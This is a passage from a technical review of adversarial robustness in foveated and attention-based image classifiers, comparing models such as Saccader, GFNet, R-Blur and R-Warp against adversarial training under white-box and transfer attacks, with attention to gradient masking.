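Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) tested attacks on *Saccader* in which the attacker has access to the model that does the cropping. Saccader uses hard attention: a controller selects patches of the image, and the classifier receives only those. The model picks six patches of 77 × 77 pixels from 361 possible positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image and averages the six predictions. Each patch covers about 12 per cent of the image.

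An appendix compares Saccader with three other models. DRAM is an older hard-attention model that also classifies from 77-pixel patches. ResNet-v2-50 is an ordinary network without attention that processes the whole image. BagNet also has no attention, and averages predictions from small patches all over the image. The perturbation budget was 2/255, too small for a person to notice. One attack was PGD with up to 300 steps, and the other was SPSA, which doesn't need the model's gradients because it estimates them from the model's outputs for up to 819,200 slightly altered versions of each picture. The figures are for 3,906 ImageNet images and count only the model's first guess.

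| Model | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BagNet | 72.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| DRAM | 66.6% | 0.9% | 5.2% |

Every model fell below 1 per cent accuracy under at least one of the attacks, and Saccader did hardly better than the ordinary ResNet. Saccader's choice of patches has no usable gradient, but PGD could still use the classifier's gradient for the patches it receives. The second attack was useful because BagNet would have looked slightly robust under PGD alone.

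Elsayed and colleagues object that Luo and colleagues tested only whether a perturbation made for one crop transferred to others. The objection seems right, and the 1.75 per cent result from 2015 already supported it. A sign attack aimed at the whole image, at 5.3 brightness steps per pixel, left AlexNet with 52 per cent accuracy on the object crop. An attack aimed at Saccader itself reduced accuracy to almost zero with a smaller budget of 2 steps per pixel. The networks and accuracy measures differ, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

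Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether choosing the patches at random would help. For comparison, they cite an adversarially trained network that kept 39.2 per cent accuracy against perturbations of up to 16/255, eight times the limit they used. The attack on that network had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error, so comparing the figures directly overstates the gap.

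### GFNet and FALcon under transfer attacks

A crop that fails against a white-box attack may still stop an attacker who works from another model. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested this on two models that crop without blurring. GFNet first processes the whole image, shrunk from 224 × 224 to 96 × 96 pixels. A second network then chooses where to take three 96 × 96 crops from the full-resolution image, and GFNet combines the evidence. FALcon starts from a grid of fixation points, grows a box around each one that seems to lie on an object, and passes the most confident box to a ResNet50 classifier.

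The perturbations were generated using ordinary networks, with a limit of 8/255 and ten steps, on 50,000 ImageNet images. When ResNet34 was the source, PGD reduced accuracy to 31.5 per cent for a plain ResNet50, 49.8 for FALcon and 57.8 for GFNet. A variant with momentum, which usually transfers better, reduced it to 20.2, 37.0 and 48.6 per cent, respectively. An adversarially trained ResNet50 scored about 47 per cent under both attacks. GFNet scored higher only because its clean accuracy was much higher, 75.9 per cent against 47.9. GFNet lost 18 points to PGD and 27 to the momentum attack, while the adversarially trained network lost less than one point to either.

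PGD perturbations generated on ResNet50 cut the plain ResNet50's accuracy to zero, while FALcon's accuracy was 31.7 per cent and GFNet's was 51.9. This comparison is uneven because the plain network faced a white-box attack and the other two did not. FALcon's classifier was a standard ResNet50 with no extra training on crops, so its result nearly repeats the 2015 finding that a perturbation becomes less effective when the view changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also give a higher figure for FALcon, 37.5 per cent, which counts an image as correct if any of the candidate boxes yields the right label. A deployed model could not use that score, because it would have no way to identify the box with the right label.

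Their most informative experiment separates the effect of cropping from the effect of shrinking. They shrank images to 96 × 96 pixels for the plain ResNet50 too, either after the attack or before it. The table gives the results for PGD with ResNet50 as the source model.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed at full size, then shrunk | Shrunk, then perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 on 96-pixel images | 52.4% | 46.0% | 0.3% |
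| GFNet | 75.9% | 51.9% | 18.0% |

Downsampling alone raised the plain network's accuracy under attack from zero to 46.0 per cent, about 6 points below its clean accuracy on small images. GFNet was only 6 points better under attack, although it had started 23 points ahead. At 128 × 128 pixels, the plain network scored 51.4 per cent and a version of GFNet trained for that size scored 46.0. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from downsampling, which requires no fixation points.

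When the attack perturbed the small images directly, GFNet's accuracy fell to 18.0 per cent with ResNet50 as the source and 34.4 per cent with ResNet34, compared with 0.3 and 13.2 per cent for the plain network. GFNet's remaining lead might come from its glimpses, but training on small inputs also gave its networks different weights, which alone makes it harder for the attack to transfer.

The gains were smaller against perturbations made on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. In a test on 1,000 images with three vision transformers as sources, GFNet led the plain ResNet50 by 3 to 9 points. FALcon was 11 points behind ResNet50 with one source and at most 2 points ahead with the other two.

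These results show that perturbations made for ordinary networks are often less effective when a model shrinks or crops the image, which has some practical value against attackers who have no stronger method. They do not show that GFNet and FALcon lack small harmful perturbations of their own, because none of the source models took glimpses. An attacker who merely suspected the defence could train a similar model and use it as the source. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this, and they present their work as a study of existing models, not a proposed defence.

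### Other models that take glimpses

Tan, Dong and Ma (2021), in *Multi-Glimpse Network*, reported a white-box result that looks much better than Saccader's under a short attack. Their model, MGNet, takes one low-resolution look at the whole image and then three closer glimpses, sampled so that gradients can flow through the choice of position. They tested it on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. After four steps of PGD, MGNet had 44.2 per cent accuracy and an ordinary ResNet-50 had 7.6. But each step moved a pixel by only 1/255, so four steps were barely enough to use the whole budget. After 300 steps MGNet's accuracy was down to 10.9 per cent, while the ResNet-50 had fallen to 1 per cent after only 20.

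Tan and colleagues suggest that the remaining gain may come from combining several predictions, which an ordinary ensemble of networks also does. Gradient masking is another possibility. To stabilise training, they reduced the gradient passing through the network that chooses glimpse positions to about 1% of its original value. If the attack used the same code, the gradient provided almost no information about how to move the glimpses.

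The newest test has a similar weakness. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, built a transformer that processes only some image patches in each layer and carries the others forward unchanged, so it skips the periphery without deleting it. On 100 ImageNet classes, the standard transformer's accuracy was 0.8 per cent under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255). The new model scored 2.5 per cent when trained to select half the patches and 18.4 per cent when trained to select a fifth. However, the attack took only five steps of 2/255, so after its random start it could move each pixel by at most 10/255, less than half the budget.

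The results at 8/255 give a stronger reason for doubt. Against the version trained to select a fifth of the patches, ten steps of Auto-PGD left 46.7 per cent accuracy, while a single-step attack with the same budget left 32.0. A ten-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, as it did on the standard transformer, where ten steps left 8.9 per cent and one step left 21.9. The reversal is a typical sign of gradient masking, probably caused by the yes-or-no comparison that the model uses to select patches, which has no useful gradient. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this comparison with a smooth approximation during training but ran the attacks without it. The model still did better than the standard transformer under every attack they tried, but an attack through the smooth version could change that lead considerably.

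The best-supported gain comes from a model that combines attention with adversarial training. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) kept the whole image and let the model weight different regions over up to 16 steps. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 16/255, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, its accuracy was 46.1 per cent, compared with 36.2 for an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and 43.4 for the best earlier defence. A gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, which is some evidence against gradient masking. Under weaker adversarial training, accuracy rose from 34.0 per cent with two attention steps to 38.7 with 16, while the ResNet scored 29.5.

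The attention model's lead over the ResNet nearly vanished when the attack could succeed by producing any wrong label. After 200 steps at 16/255, the attention model scored 9.8 per cent and the ResNet 6.3. Zoran and colleagues had also changed the underlying network to produce a finer map of the image, with 28 × 28 positions instead of the usual 7 × 7, which may account for part of the improvement. Because the model never discards the background, its results support adding attention to adversarial training but provide little evidence about whether deleting the periphery helps.

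## Training on images blurred around a fixation point

R-Blur keeps the background but blurs it. It filters images before they reach an ordinary network, which Shah and Raj trained on the blurred images. They then attacked the filter and the network together, using gradients computed through the blur. In several of the cropping tests, the attacker lacked that kind of access to the defence, so the R-Blur results are better evidence of how well foveation works against an attacker who knows about it.

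### From image to foveated view

R-Blur first adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, in imitation of the random firing of the eye's light-sensitive cells. It then works out how far each pixel is from the fixation point (x_f, y_f), as a fraction of the image width W:

$$e = \frac{\max(|x-x_f|,\ |y-y_f|)}{W}$$

Taking the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances makes the zones of equal eccentricity square, so the software can cut them out quickly.

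Each pixel then gets a colour acuity, which stands for the cones:

$$D_C(e) = \max\left[\exp(-e/0.12),\ \frac{0.255}{1+(e/0.3)^2}\right]$$

The exponential applies close to the fixation point, and the flatter second curve applies from about a fifth of the image's width away. The formula as Shah and Raj print it gives an acuity of about 4.2 at the fixation point, which would make the blur width negative, so this version rescales the curve to give 1 there. A second acuity, for grey vision, represents the rods. It is zero at the fixation point and rises outwards, but never exceeds 0.12.

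R-Blur makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the noisy image and blurs each with a Gaussian of width

$$\sigma = 0.05\,W\,(1 - D)$$

where D is the acuity for that copy. Finally, it mixes the two copies pixel by pixel, in proportion to their acuities. The table gives the results for a 224-pixel image. Its fourth column uses the earlier rule that a blur halves the amplitude of a wave whose period is about 5.3σ.

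| Distance from fixation point | Eccentricity e | σ of the colour copy | Period of the wave it halves | Grey copy's share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 0.10 | 6.3 pixels | 34 pixels | about 15% |
| 56 pixels | 0.25 | 9.5 pixels | 51 pixels | about 40% |
| 112 pixels | 0.50 | 10.4 pixels | 56 pixels | about 63% |

The blur increases steeply with distance from the fixation point, but hardly changes beyond a quarter of the image's width. The result therefore resembles a sharp window in an evenly blurred picture more than the steady loss of sharpness in human vision. The blur is also much stronger than a person's would be for an image that fills 20° of their view.

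A "viewing distance" setting widens the sharp window and pushes the rest of the curve outwards, so the widths in the table are upper limits. In most tests the window was 48 pixels wide and covered 4.6 per cent of the image's area. Wider and narrower windows both lowered accuracy on ImageNet, with and without an attack.

During training, Shah and Raj picked a random fixation point for every 32 images and varied the viewing distance. At test time, DeepGaze-III generated five fixation points per image, and the model averaged the network's scores over the five views.

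### Accuracy under white-box attack

The attack was Auto-PGD with 25 steps, and it could change the whole image. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shah and Raj used Ecoset, which has 1.4 million photographs in 565 categories of everyday objects, and Ecoset-10, which contains its ten largest categories. The budgets of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 correspond to about half, one and two brightness steps. Each cell gives the accuracy with R-Blur, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the same network without it.

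| Dataset | Categories | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84% (56%) | 77% (18%) | 57% (0%) |
| Ecoset-10 | 10 | 81% (27%) | 70% (2%) | 44% (0%) |
| Ecoset | 565 | 44% (3%) | 26% (0%) | 6% (0%) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 35% (0%) | 18% (0%) | 2% (0%) |

R-Blur helps at every perturbation budget, but its protection shrinks quickly as the number of categories grows. Ecoset-10 and Ecoset contain similar photographs, yet at a budget of 0.008 accuracy is 44 per cent on Ecoset-10 and 6 per cent on Ecoset. With more categories, an attacker has more similar labels to push an image towards. The large gains on ten-category data are therefore a poor guide to how R-Blur would perform in a general-purpose classifier.

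Results under ℓ2 budgets were almost the same. On ImageNet, R-Blur scored 35, 17 and 2 per cent at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2.

R-Blur also lowers accuracy on clean images. The table below compares R-Blur with two other defences built on the same kind of network, using ImageNet accuracy averaged over the white-box attacks.

| Model | Clean | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
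| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

Adversarial training and R-Blur reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, but adversarial training produced two and a half times as much robustness. The gap was similar on Ecoset, at 47.5 per cent for adversarial training and 23.8 per cent for R-Blur. Shah and Raj expected this because adversarial training had exposed the network to the kind of perturbation used in the test.

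VOneBlock is the front end of VOneNet, another defence borrowed from biology. It replaces a network's first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, made of filters, simple non-linear responses and random noise. It treats the whole image alike, with no fixation point. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was 4, 9 and 2 points below R-Blur's at the three per-pixel budgets, but it lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points, while R-Blur lowered it by almost 10. It also classified each image from a single view, while R-Blur averaged five. A user who cares mainly about clean images might reasonably prefer VOneBlock. R-Warp, which samples the image unevenly instead of blurring it, was much less accurate than either under attack.

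### Corruptions and certificates

R-Blur did best on common corruptions, the damage that weather, camera faults and compression do to images. Shah and Raj applied 17 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On ImageNet, R-Blur was no better than the plain network at the mildest level (52 per cent against 53), but at the most severe it scored 23 per cent, against 13 for the plain network and 18 for the adversarially trained one.

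Some of this lead probably comes from training on similar distortions. Shah and Raj left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because R-Blur applies both, but seven of the remaining 17 corruptions were other kinds of noise or blur. They argue that training on one type of noise does not usually help with another, and R-Blur also had the highest median accuracy against the worst corruptions in most of the other categories. The result seems to be solid evidence that training on degraded images makes a network less sensitive to image quality, but it provides no evidence about an attacker who searches for the worst possible change.

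They also computed certified radii, which guarantee that no perturbation below a certain length can change the answer. The method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label turns up with probability at least p under Gaussian noise of width σ_c, it remains the most common one for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$r = \sigma_c\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

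where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ_c = 0.25 and p = 0.977, for instance, r is 0.5. Shah and Raj used 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 images from ImageNet and 200 from Ecoset, and fixed the fixation points in advance.

They compared R-Blur with a network trained only on noisy images. When the certification noise matched the training noise of 0.125, the noise-trained network had slightly higher certified accuracy. When they doubled the certification noise to 0.25, R-Blur's certified accuracy on ImageNet was more than 10 points higher at a radius of about 1. The second comparison is unfair to the noise-trained network, because a defender who wanted certificates at the larger radius could have trained it on the stronger noise.

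The guarantee applies only to a majority vote over thousands of noisy copies, whereas the R-Blur model in the attack experiments uses five views. A radius of 1 is also small for an attacker who changes the whole image. Changing each of the 150,528 input values by ε gives a perturbation of length 388ε, so a radius of 1 covers a change of only about 0.0026 per value, or two-thirds of a brightness step.

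### How much of the gain comes from foveation

R-Blur combines several changes, some of them unrelated to foveation. Shah and Raj removed its components one at a time and also tested simpler transforms that process the whole image uniformly. All figures in the table are for Ecoset-10 with an attack budget of 0.008.

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| Preset fixation points instead of predicted ones | 88% | 45% |
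| No desaturation | 89% | 43% |
| One central fixation point | 88% | 34% |
| No blur | 87% | 17% |
| No noise | 90% | 11% |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur only | 88% | 5% |
| Uniform desaturation only | 92% | 0% |

Removing noise lowers the score most (33 points), followed by removing blur (27) and the use of several fixation points (10). Removing desaturation and removing the prediction of fixation points each change the score by one point, which could be due to chance, since a score on 1,000 test images can vary by about 3 points either way.

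The lower half of the table gives a smaller estimate of what foveation adds. A network trained with noise and uniform blur reached 36 per cent under attack, so the uneven blur, desaturation and five fixation points together added only 8 points under attack and 4 on clean images. With a single central fixation point, R-Blur scored 34 per cent, no better than uniform blur and noise.

Most of foveation's benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from averaging over several views, which might help any model. Shah and Raj tested a network that averages its scores over five rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image. It scored 49 per cent on Ecoset-10 at a budget of 0.002, against 27 for the plain network, but 0 at 0.008, so averaging alone is not enough at the larger budget. However, that network had no noise or blur, and a version with both would have been the right control for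 R-Blur.

The model without blur scored 17 per cent, although it still has noise, desaturation and five fixation points, while noise alone scored 30. These results are hard to reconcile unless desaturation and repeated fixation lower the score when there is no blur, or the two models differed in some other way. Shah and Raj do not discuss the discrepancy. Full R-Blur gains 14 points over the noise-only network, about half its gain over the model without blur.

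Their ImageNet controls point the same way.

| ImageNet model | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform blur only | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Noise only | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| R-Blur | 35% | 18% | 2% |

At the smallest budget, training on noisy images is almost as effective as R-Blur. R-Blur's other components help mainly at 0.004, where it leads by 8 points, and most of that lead is gone at 0.008. VOneBlock scores about 31, 9 and 0 per cent at the three budgets, which is also close to the noise-only network.

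The noise probably works by changing what the network learns in training. During the attacks, Shah and Raj drew one noise pattern and added it to every test image, so the attacker faced a fixed, known offset, which cannot mask a perturbation. The protection must therefore come from training on noisy images, which most likely taught the network to rely less on faint detail. This fits their hypothesis about exposure to degraded images better than it fits the idea that foveation acts as a filter.

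Another of their tests counts more directly against the filter idea. They varied the factor of 0.05 in the formula for σ and found that raising it above 0.01 made little difference to accuracy on clean or attacked images. At 0.01 the blur is at most about 2.2 pixels wide, and a wave with a period of 16 pixels keeps 68 per cent of its amplitude. At 0.05 the far periphery loses that wave completely. If R-Blur worked mainly by removing the peripheral part of the perturbation, this fivefold increase in blur should have helped a lot. Shah and Raj call the result surprising. The attack may shift to coarser patterns or into the sharp window as the blur grows, but they did not measure where its perturbations lay.

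### Checks for gradient masking

Shah and Raj checked for gradient masking in several ways, mostly on ImageNet:

- They tried up to 100 attack steps, but going beyond 25 gained the attack only about 0.1 points.
- They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Accuracy was at most 3 points lower than under Auto-PGD.
- They averaged ten gradient samples at each step, a usual remedy for randomness, and the attack did no better.
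- They computed gradients as if R-Blur were absent, a trick known as a straight-through estimate. This made the attack much weaker, and accuracy rose from about 19 to 52 per cent.

The AutoAttack result is the most reassuring, because masked gradients should not affect AutoAttack's gradient-free component. Averaging the gradients is a weaker check, because if the noise pattern stayed fixed there too, the ten samples were identical and averaging could not have changed the result. The table of white-box results is some further evidence, since accuracy falls towards zero as the perturbation budget grows, which often does not happen when gradients are masked.

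The straight-through result also supports the earlier calculation about attackers who ignore the blur, because a test with the wrong gradient would have overstated the defence by 33 points.

This may help explain why uniform blur did much better in *Dithering Defense* (2026), which tested it as a preprocessing step for vision foundation models, large image networks that serve many tasks. Under an attack called SIA, classification accuracy with blur alone was 69.7 per cent, and 67.4 per cent when the attack was adapted to the defence. In the R-Blur controls, accuracy with uniform blur fell to 1 per cent on ImageNet, but the models, tasks and attacks differ, so the results are not directly comparable. The adapted attack used a straight-through estimate for the dithering defences. If it also did so for blur, it was weaker than an attack that computed gradients through the blur would have been,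 and the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the blurred model is robust.

R-Blur's gain is probably not an artefact of masked gradients, but the checks leave out one case, an attacker who can move the fixation points. Shah and Raj computed these points on clean images and kept them fixed during the attack.

### The oracle test

Predicting where people look gave R-Blur no benefit over using five preset points and made it slower. On one graphics card, the model processed 111 images a second with preset points and 29 with predicted ones, compared with 370 for the plain network. Shah and Raj therefore tested how much a better choice of fixation point could achieve by trying 49 points on a regular grid and counting an image as correct if the network gave the right label from at least one of them.

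With this perfect choice of fixation point, clean accuracy rose by 5 percentage points on Ecoset-10, 11 on Ecoset and 10 on ImageNet, bringing R-Blur level with the plain ResNet. Accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.004 rose less. For some images, only a few of the 49 fixation points worked, and these were not always at the centre or in the corners, where preset points would be.

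Like FALcon's more generous score, the clean result is an upper limit, because picking the right answer requires the label. Any classifier would do better with 49 attempts per image, and Shah and Raj did not test the plain network the same way, for example by counting it correct if any of 49 crops gave the right answer. Some of the 10 points on ImageNet must come from the extra guesses.

For the attacked images, the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each of the 49 fixation points, with the gaze fixed at that point. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood the attack at one or more points, which is a stricter test than it sounds because each attack was made specifically for its point. However, this produced 49 different perturbed images for every photograph, whereas a real attacker submits one. The model then has to choose its fixation points from that image,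 without the label and while the perturbation may be influencing the choice. The test therefore shows that good fixation points often exist, but not whether a model under attack could find them.

### How R-Blur compares with adversarial training in 2026

The usual ImageNet robustness test allows changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, twice the largest budget in the R-Blur experiments. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 30 ImageNet models listed there and found an average accuracy of 46.69 per cent under attack. The best model scored 62.12 per cent under attack and 78.80 per cent on clean images.

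The leading entry combines an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The add-on's benefit is somewhat doubtful. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an attack adapted to MeanSparse cut the score of a network using it from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent, just below the 73.71 per cent the same network scored without it, and RobustBench records a similar reversal on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet score hardly depends on the add-on, though. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, checked four adversarially trained networks on 1,000 images, and their Swin-L scored 62.3 per cent without MeanSparse.

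Larger models do even better. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter transformer on about a billion images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). The table compares it with the networks that Reznik and colleagues checked, all at 4/255 under AutoAttack.

| Adversarially trained model | Source | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Reznik and colleagues | 71.0% | 42.2% |
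| ViT-B/16 | Reznik and colleagues | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Reznik and colleagues | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Reznik and colleagues | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report reaching a slightly higher figure under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 71.54 per cent, by adding synthetic training images and enlarging the model.

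R-Blur had 2 per cent accuracy left at half this budget. Much of the gap is due to scale, since R-Blur's network was a widened 18-layer ResNet trained for 25 epochs, and the fairest comparison is still the one on equal networks, 17.2 per cent against 43.5. Even so, scale has weakened one argument for looking to biology, that adversarial training protects only against the perturbations used in training. The billion-parameter model was trained only against per-pixel perturbations, yet Wang and colleagues report 70.4 per cent accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 2. R-Blur scored 2 per cent on ImageNet at the same budget.

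R-Blur lowers clean accuracy at least as much as adversarial training does. Bunzel found that the adversarially trained ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same design, while R-Blur lost 9.8 points. R-Blur does train faster. Shah and Raj found that adversarial training slowed learning by a factor of 1.8 and R-Blur by 1.1, although once trained, R-Blur takes at least three times as long per image when it uses five fixation points. They did not combine R-Blur with adversarial training, so it is unclear whether foveation would add anything to a network that is already robust.

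## Uneven sampling and pooled peripheral features

R-Blur keeps the same pixel density in the periphery as at the fixation point, although heavy blur leaves most peripheral pixels with little information. The eye takes fewer samples further from the fixation point. Some foveated models copy this by sampling the image on a warped grid or in log-polar coordinates, and others replace peripheral detail with a summary of its texture. All of these methods affect adversarial perturbations somewhat differently from blur.

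### What happens to a peripheral perturbation

A warped grid places samples close together near the fixation point and further apart towards the edge. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human Eyes–Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, use the rule

$$e = \frac{N\,\sinh(2b\rho/N)}{2\,\sinh(bn/N)}$$

Here ρ is a sample's distance from the centre of the n × n output, and the model reads that sample from the N × N original at distance e from the fixation point. The constant b sets the strength of the foveation. The table uses their setting, b = 12, for a 224-pixel image reduced to 64 × 64 samples, with the fixation point in the middle.

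| Distance from fixation point | Gap to the next sample outwards | Gap to the next sample sideways | Image pixels per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 0.6 |
| 20 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 2.8 |
| 56 pixels | 6.1 pixels | 2.2 pixels | 13 |
| 112 pixels | 12.0 pixels | 3.5 pixels | 42 |

The region more than 56 pixels from the fixation point covers 80 per cent of the image but gets only about 40 per cent of the samples. If every sample mattered equally to the score, an attacker with a per-pixel budget would have about half as much influence from that region as under even sampling, which is still substantial.

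Sampling an image sparsely without smoothing it first can cause aliasing, which image-scaling attacks exploit. Choi and colleagues smooth the image first, with Gaussian widths of up to 5 pixels, but they report in their 2022 preprint that every filter is 7 × 7 pixels, which cuts off most of the widest Gaussian. Near the edge, a wave with a period of 16 pixels keeps more than 70 per cent of its amplitude after smoothing. The samples are too far apart in the outward direction to record this wave correctly, so the network receives a coarser one.

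Log-polar coordinates describe each point by the logarithm of its distance from the fixation point, ln r, and its angle, θ. The model takes evenly spaced samples of both, so enlarging an object around the fixation point only shifts the sampled image along the ln r axis, and rotating the object only shifts it along the θ axis. The gaps between samples grow in proportion to r. The model takes as many samples between 5 and 10 pixels from the fixation point as between 40 and 80, although the outer ring has 64 times the area. Away from the centre, the outward gaps in the table's warped grid also grow with distance, and are about a ninth of r.

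Pooled texture works differently. The model divides the periphery into regions that grow with eccentricity and replaces the content of each with a pattern that has similar statistics, such as contrast. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, note that human peripheral vision seems to rely on such summaries, which would help explain crowding. The summaries are not linear. If a region has pixel values x and the attacker adds δ, its variance becomes

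$$\mathrm{Var}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,\delta) + \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

Suppose δ moves each pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness steps. Strong blur would erase nearly all of this change, but the change would still raise the variance within each patch. The standard deviation of brightness would rise from 4 steps to 8.9 in a patch of sky, but only from 40 to 40.8 in a patch of grass. An attacker who instead brightened the light pixels and darkened the dark ones by 8 steps could raise the grass patch's standard deviation to about 47.

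Texture pooling therefore stops an attacker from drawing a precise shape in the periphery, but the attacker can still change how rough the periphery looks or how much contrast it has. Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, found that networks with texture in the periphery stayed more sensitive to high spatial frequencies than networks with a matching blur. They count this as an advantage for recognition, but it may be a weakness for a defence, since most of the energy in ordinary attacks is at those frequencies.

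### R-Warp

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) ran the first substantial robustness test of uneven sampling in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. Later papers cite the first author as Vuyyuru. Their "retinal fixations" model resamples a 320-pixel image on a grid modelled on the density of cones. The output is also 320 pixels wide, so the centre is magnified and the periphery squeezed. Shah and Raj call this sampling method R-Warp.

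Reddy and colleagues' second model, "cortical fixations", crops squares 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide around the fixation point. It smooths and shrinks them to 40 × 40 pixels, then sends each through its own branch of the network. Both models average their scores over five preset fixation points. They were compared with a plain ResNet and with a "coarse fixations" model, which averages over five ordinary crops.

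Most of the tests used ten hand-picked ImageNet categories that look very different, such as pandas, sharks and bees. The usual attack was five steps of PGD on the whole image, with gradients passed through the sampling. For perturbations up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two models beat the better baseline by 0 to 30 percentage points, depending on the attack. Above that, they made no significant difference. The gains were about the same with 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, both models were less robust than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy was close to zero at 0.05.

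R-Warp achieved this without losing clean accuracy. On the full ImageNet it scored 62.9 per cent, compared with 59.5 for the plain ResNet, 61.3 for coarse fixations and 56.3 for the cortical model.

Some of the published figures overstate the defence's robustness, because they count an attack as successful only if the correct label drops out of the model's top three guesses among ten categories. By that measure, R-Warp kept 84 per cent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.005, 60 per cent at 0.01 and 24 per cent at 0.02. But the attack only lowered the probability of the correct label and did not try to raise three wrong labels above it. Another attack, at a budget of 0.005, tried to make the model assign at least 80 per cent confidence to a chosen wrong label. It succeeded on 44 per cent of the images that both R-Warp and the plain ResNet had classified correctly, so R-Warp's top-one accuracy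 on those images under attack was at most 56 per cent.

Reddy and colleagues then removed parts of each model to find out which ones mattered:

- R-Warp consistently beat coarse fixations, so looking at several regions was not enough.
- Shrinking the image evenly and enlarging it again made the network less robust than the best baseline.
- For the cortical model, splitting the network into branches did not help by itself, and Gaussian blur helped a little.
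- Using only the largest square, smoothed and shrunk, helped more than blur but less than all four squares together.

They conclude that R-Warp is robust mainly because it samples images unevenly, and speculate that this teaches the network to use larger features. That is plausible, but training also used a random fixation point each time, so the network saw each object stretched and squeezed in many different ways. No control applied similar distortions without sampling the periphery more sparsely, so the gain may come from the varied training images.

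Gradient masking does not seem to explain the results. At a budget of 0.005, perturbations made on the plain ResNet left R-Warp with 93 per cent accuracy, while the direct attack just described left it with 56 per cent. PGD also did at least as well as a single-step attack at every budget. Other checks are weaker. The comparison with an attack that needs no gradients used a single picture of a panda. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, R-Warp kept 81 per cent accuracy and the plain ResNet kept 69 per cent. This attack normally defeats an undefended network completely, so the settings were probably too weak.

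### Why R-Warp did worse in later tests

Shah and Raj attacked R-Warp with 25 steps of Auto-PGD and found it up to 33 points less accurate than R-Blur. R-Blur scored 35 per cent on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 0.002, so a 33-point gap there would leave R-Warp with about 2 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of up to 30 points at much larger budgets.

The number of categories probably explains much of the difference. At a budget of 0.002, Shah and Raj's plain network still had some accuracy on ten categories but none on ImageNet. A defence like R-Warp helps at budgets where an ordinary network is starting to fail. With a thousand categories, almost all of those budgets may be smaller than the ones Shah and Raj used. Their attack was also stronger, although the 20-step results suggest that extra steps alone would not have removed the gain.

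R-Blur adds noise to the image and R-Warp does not, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about warping and blurring than it seems to. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 0.002, noise alone was almost as effective as R-Blur, so nearly all of R-Blur's lead over R-Warp at that budget could come from the noise. Training R-Warp on noisy images too would have made the comparison fairer.

A second re-test gave more favourable results. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, ran Auto-PGD against four biologically inspired models, three of them, including R-Warp, on CIFAR-10. Such models roughly matched adversarially trained networks, and sometimes beat them, at budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255, but fell behind at 4/255 and 8/255.

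Machiraju and colleagues also measured accuracy on common corruptions. The table gives some results for R-Warp and for ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network.

| Corruption | Plain network | R-Warp | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 77.5% | 87.7% | 79.6% |
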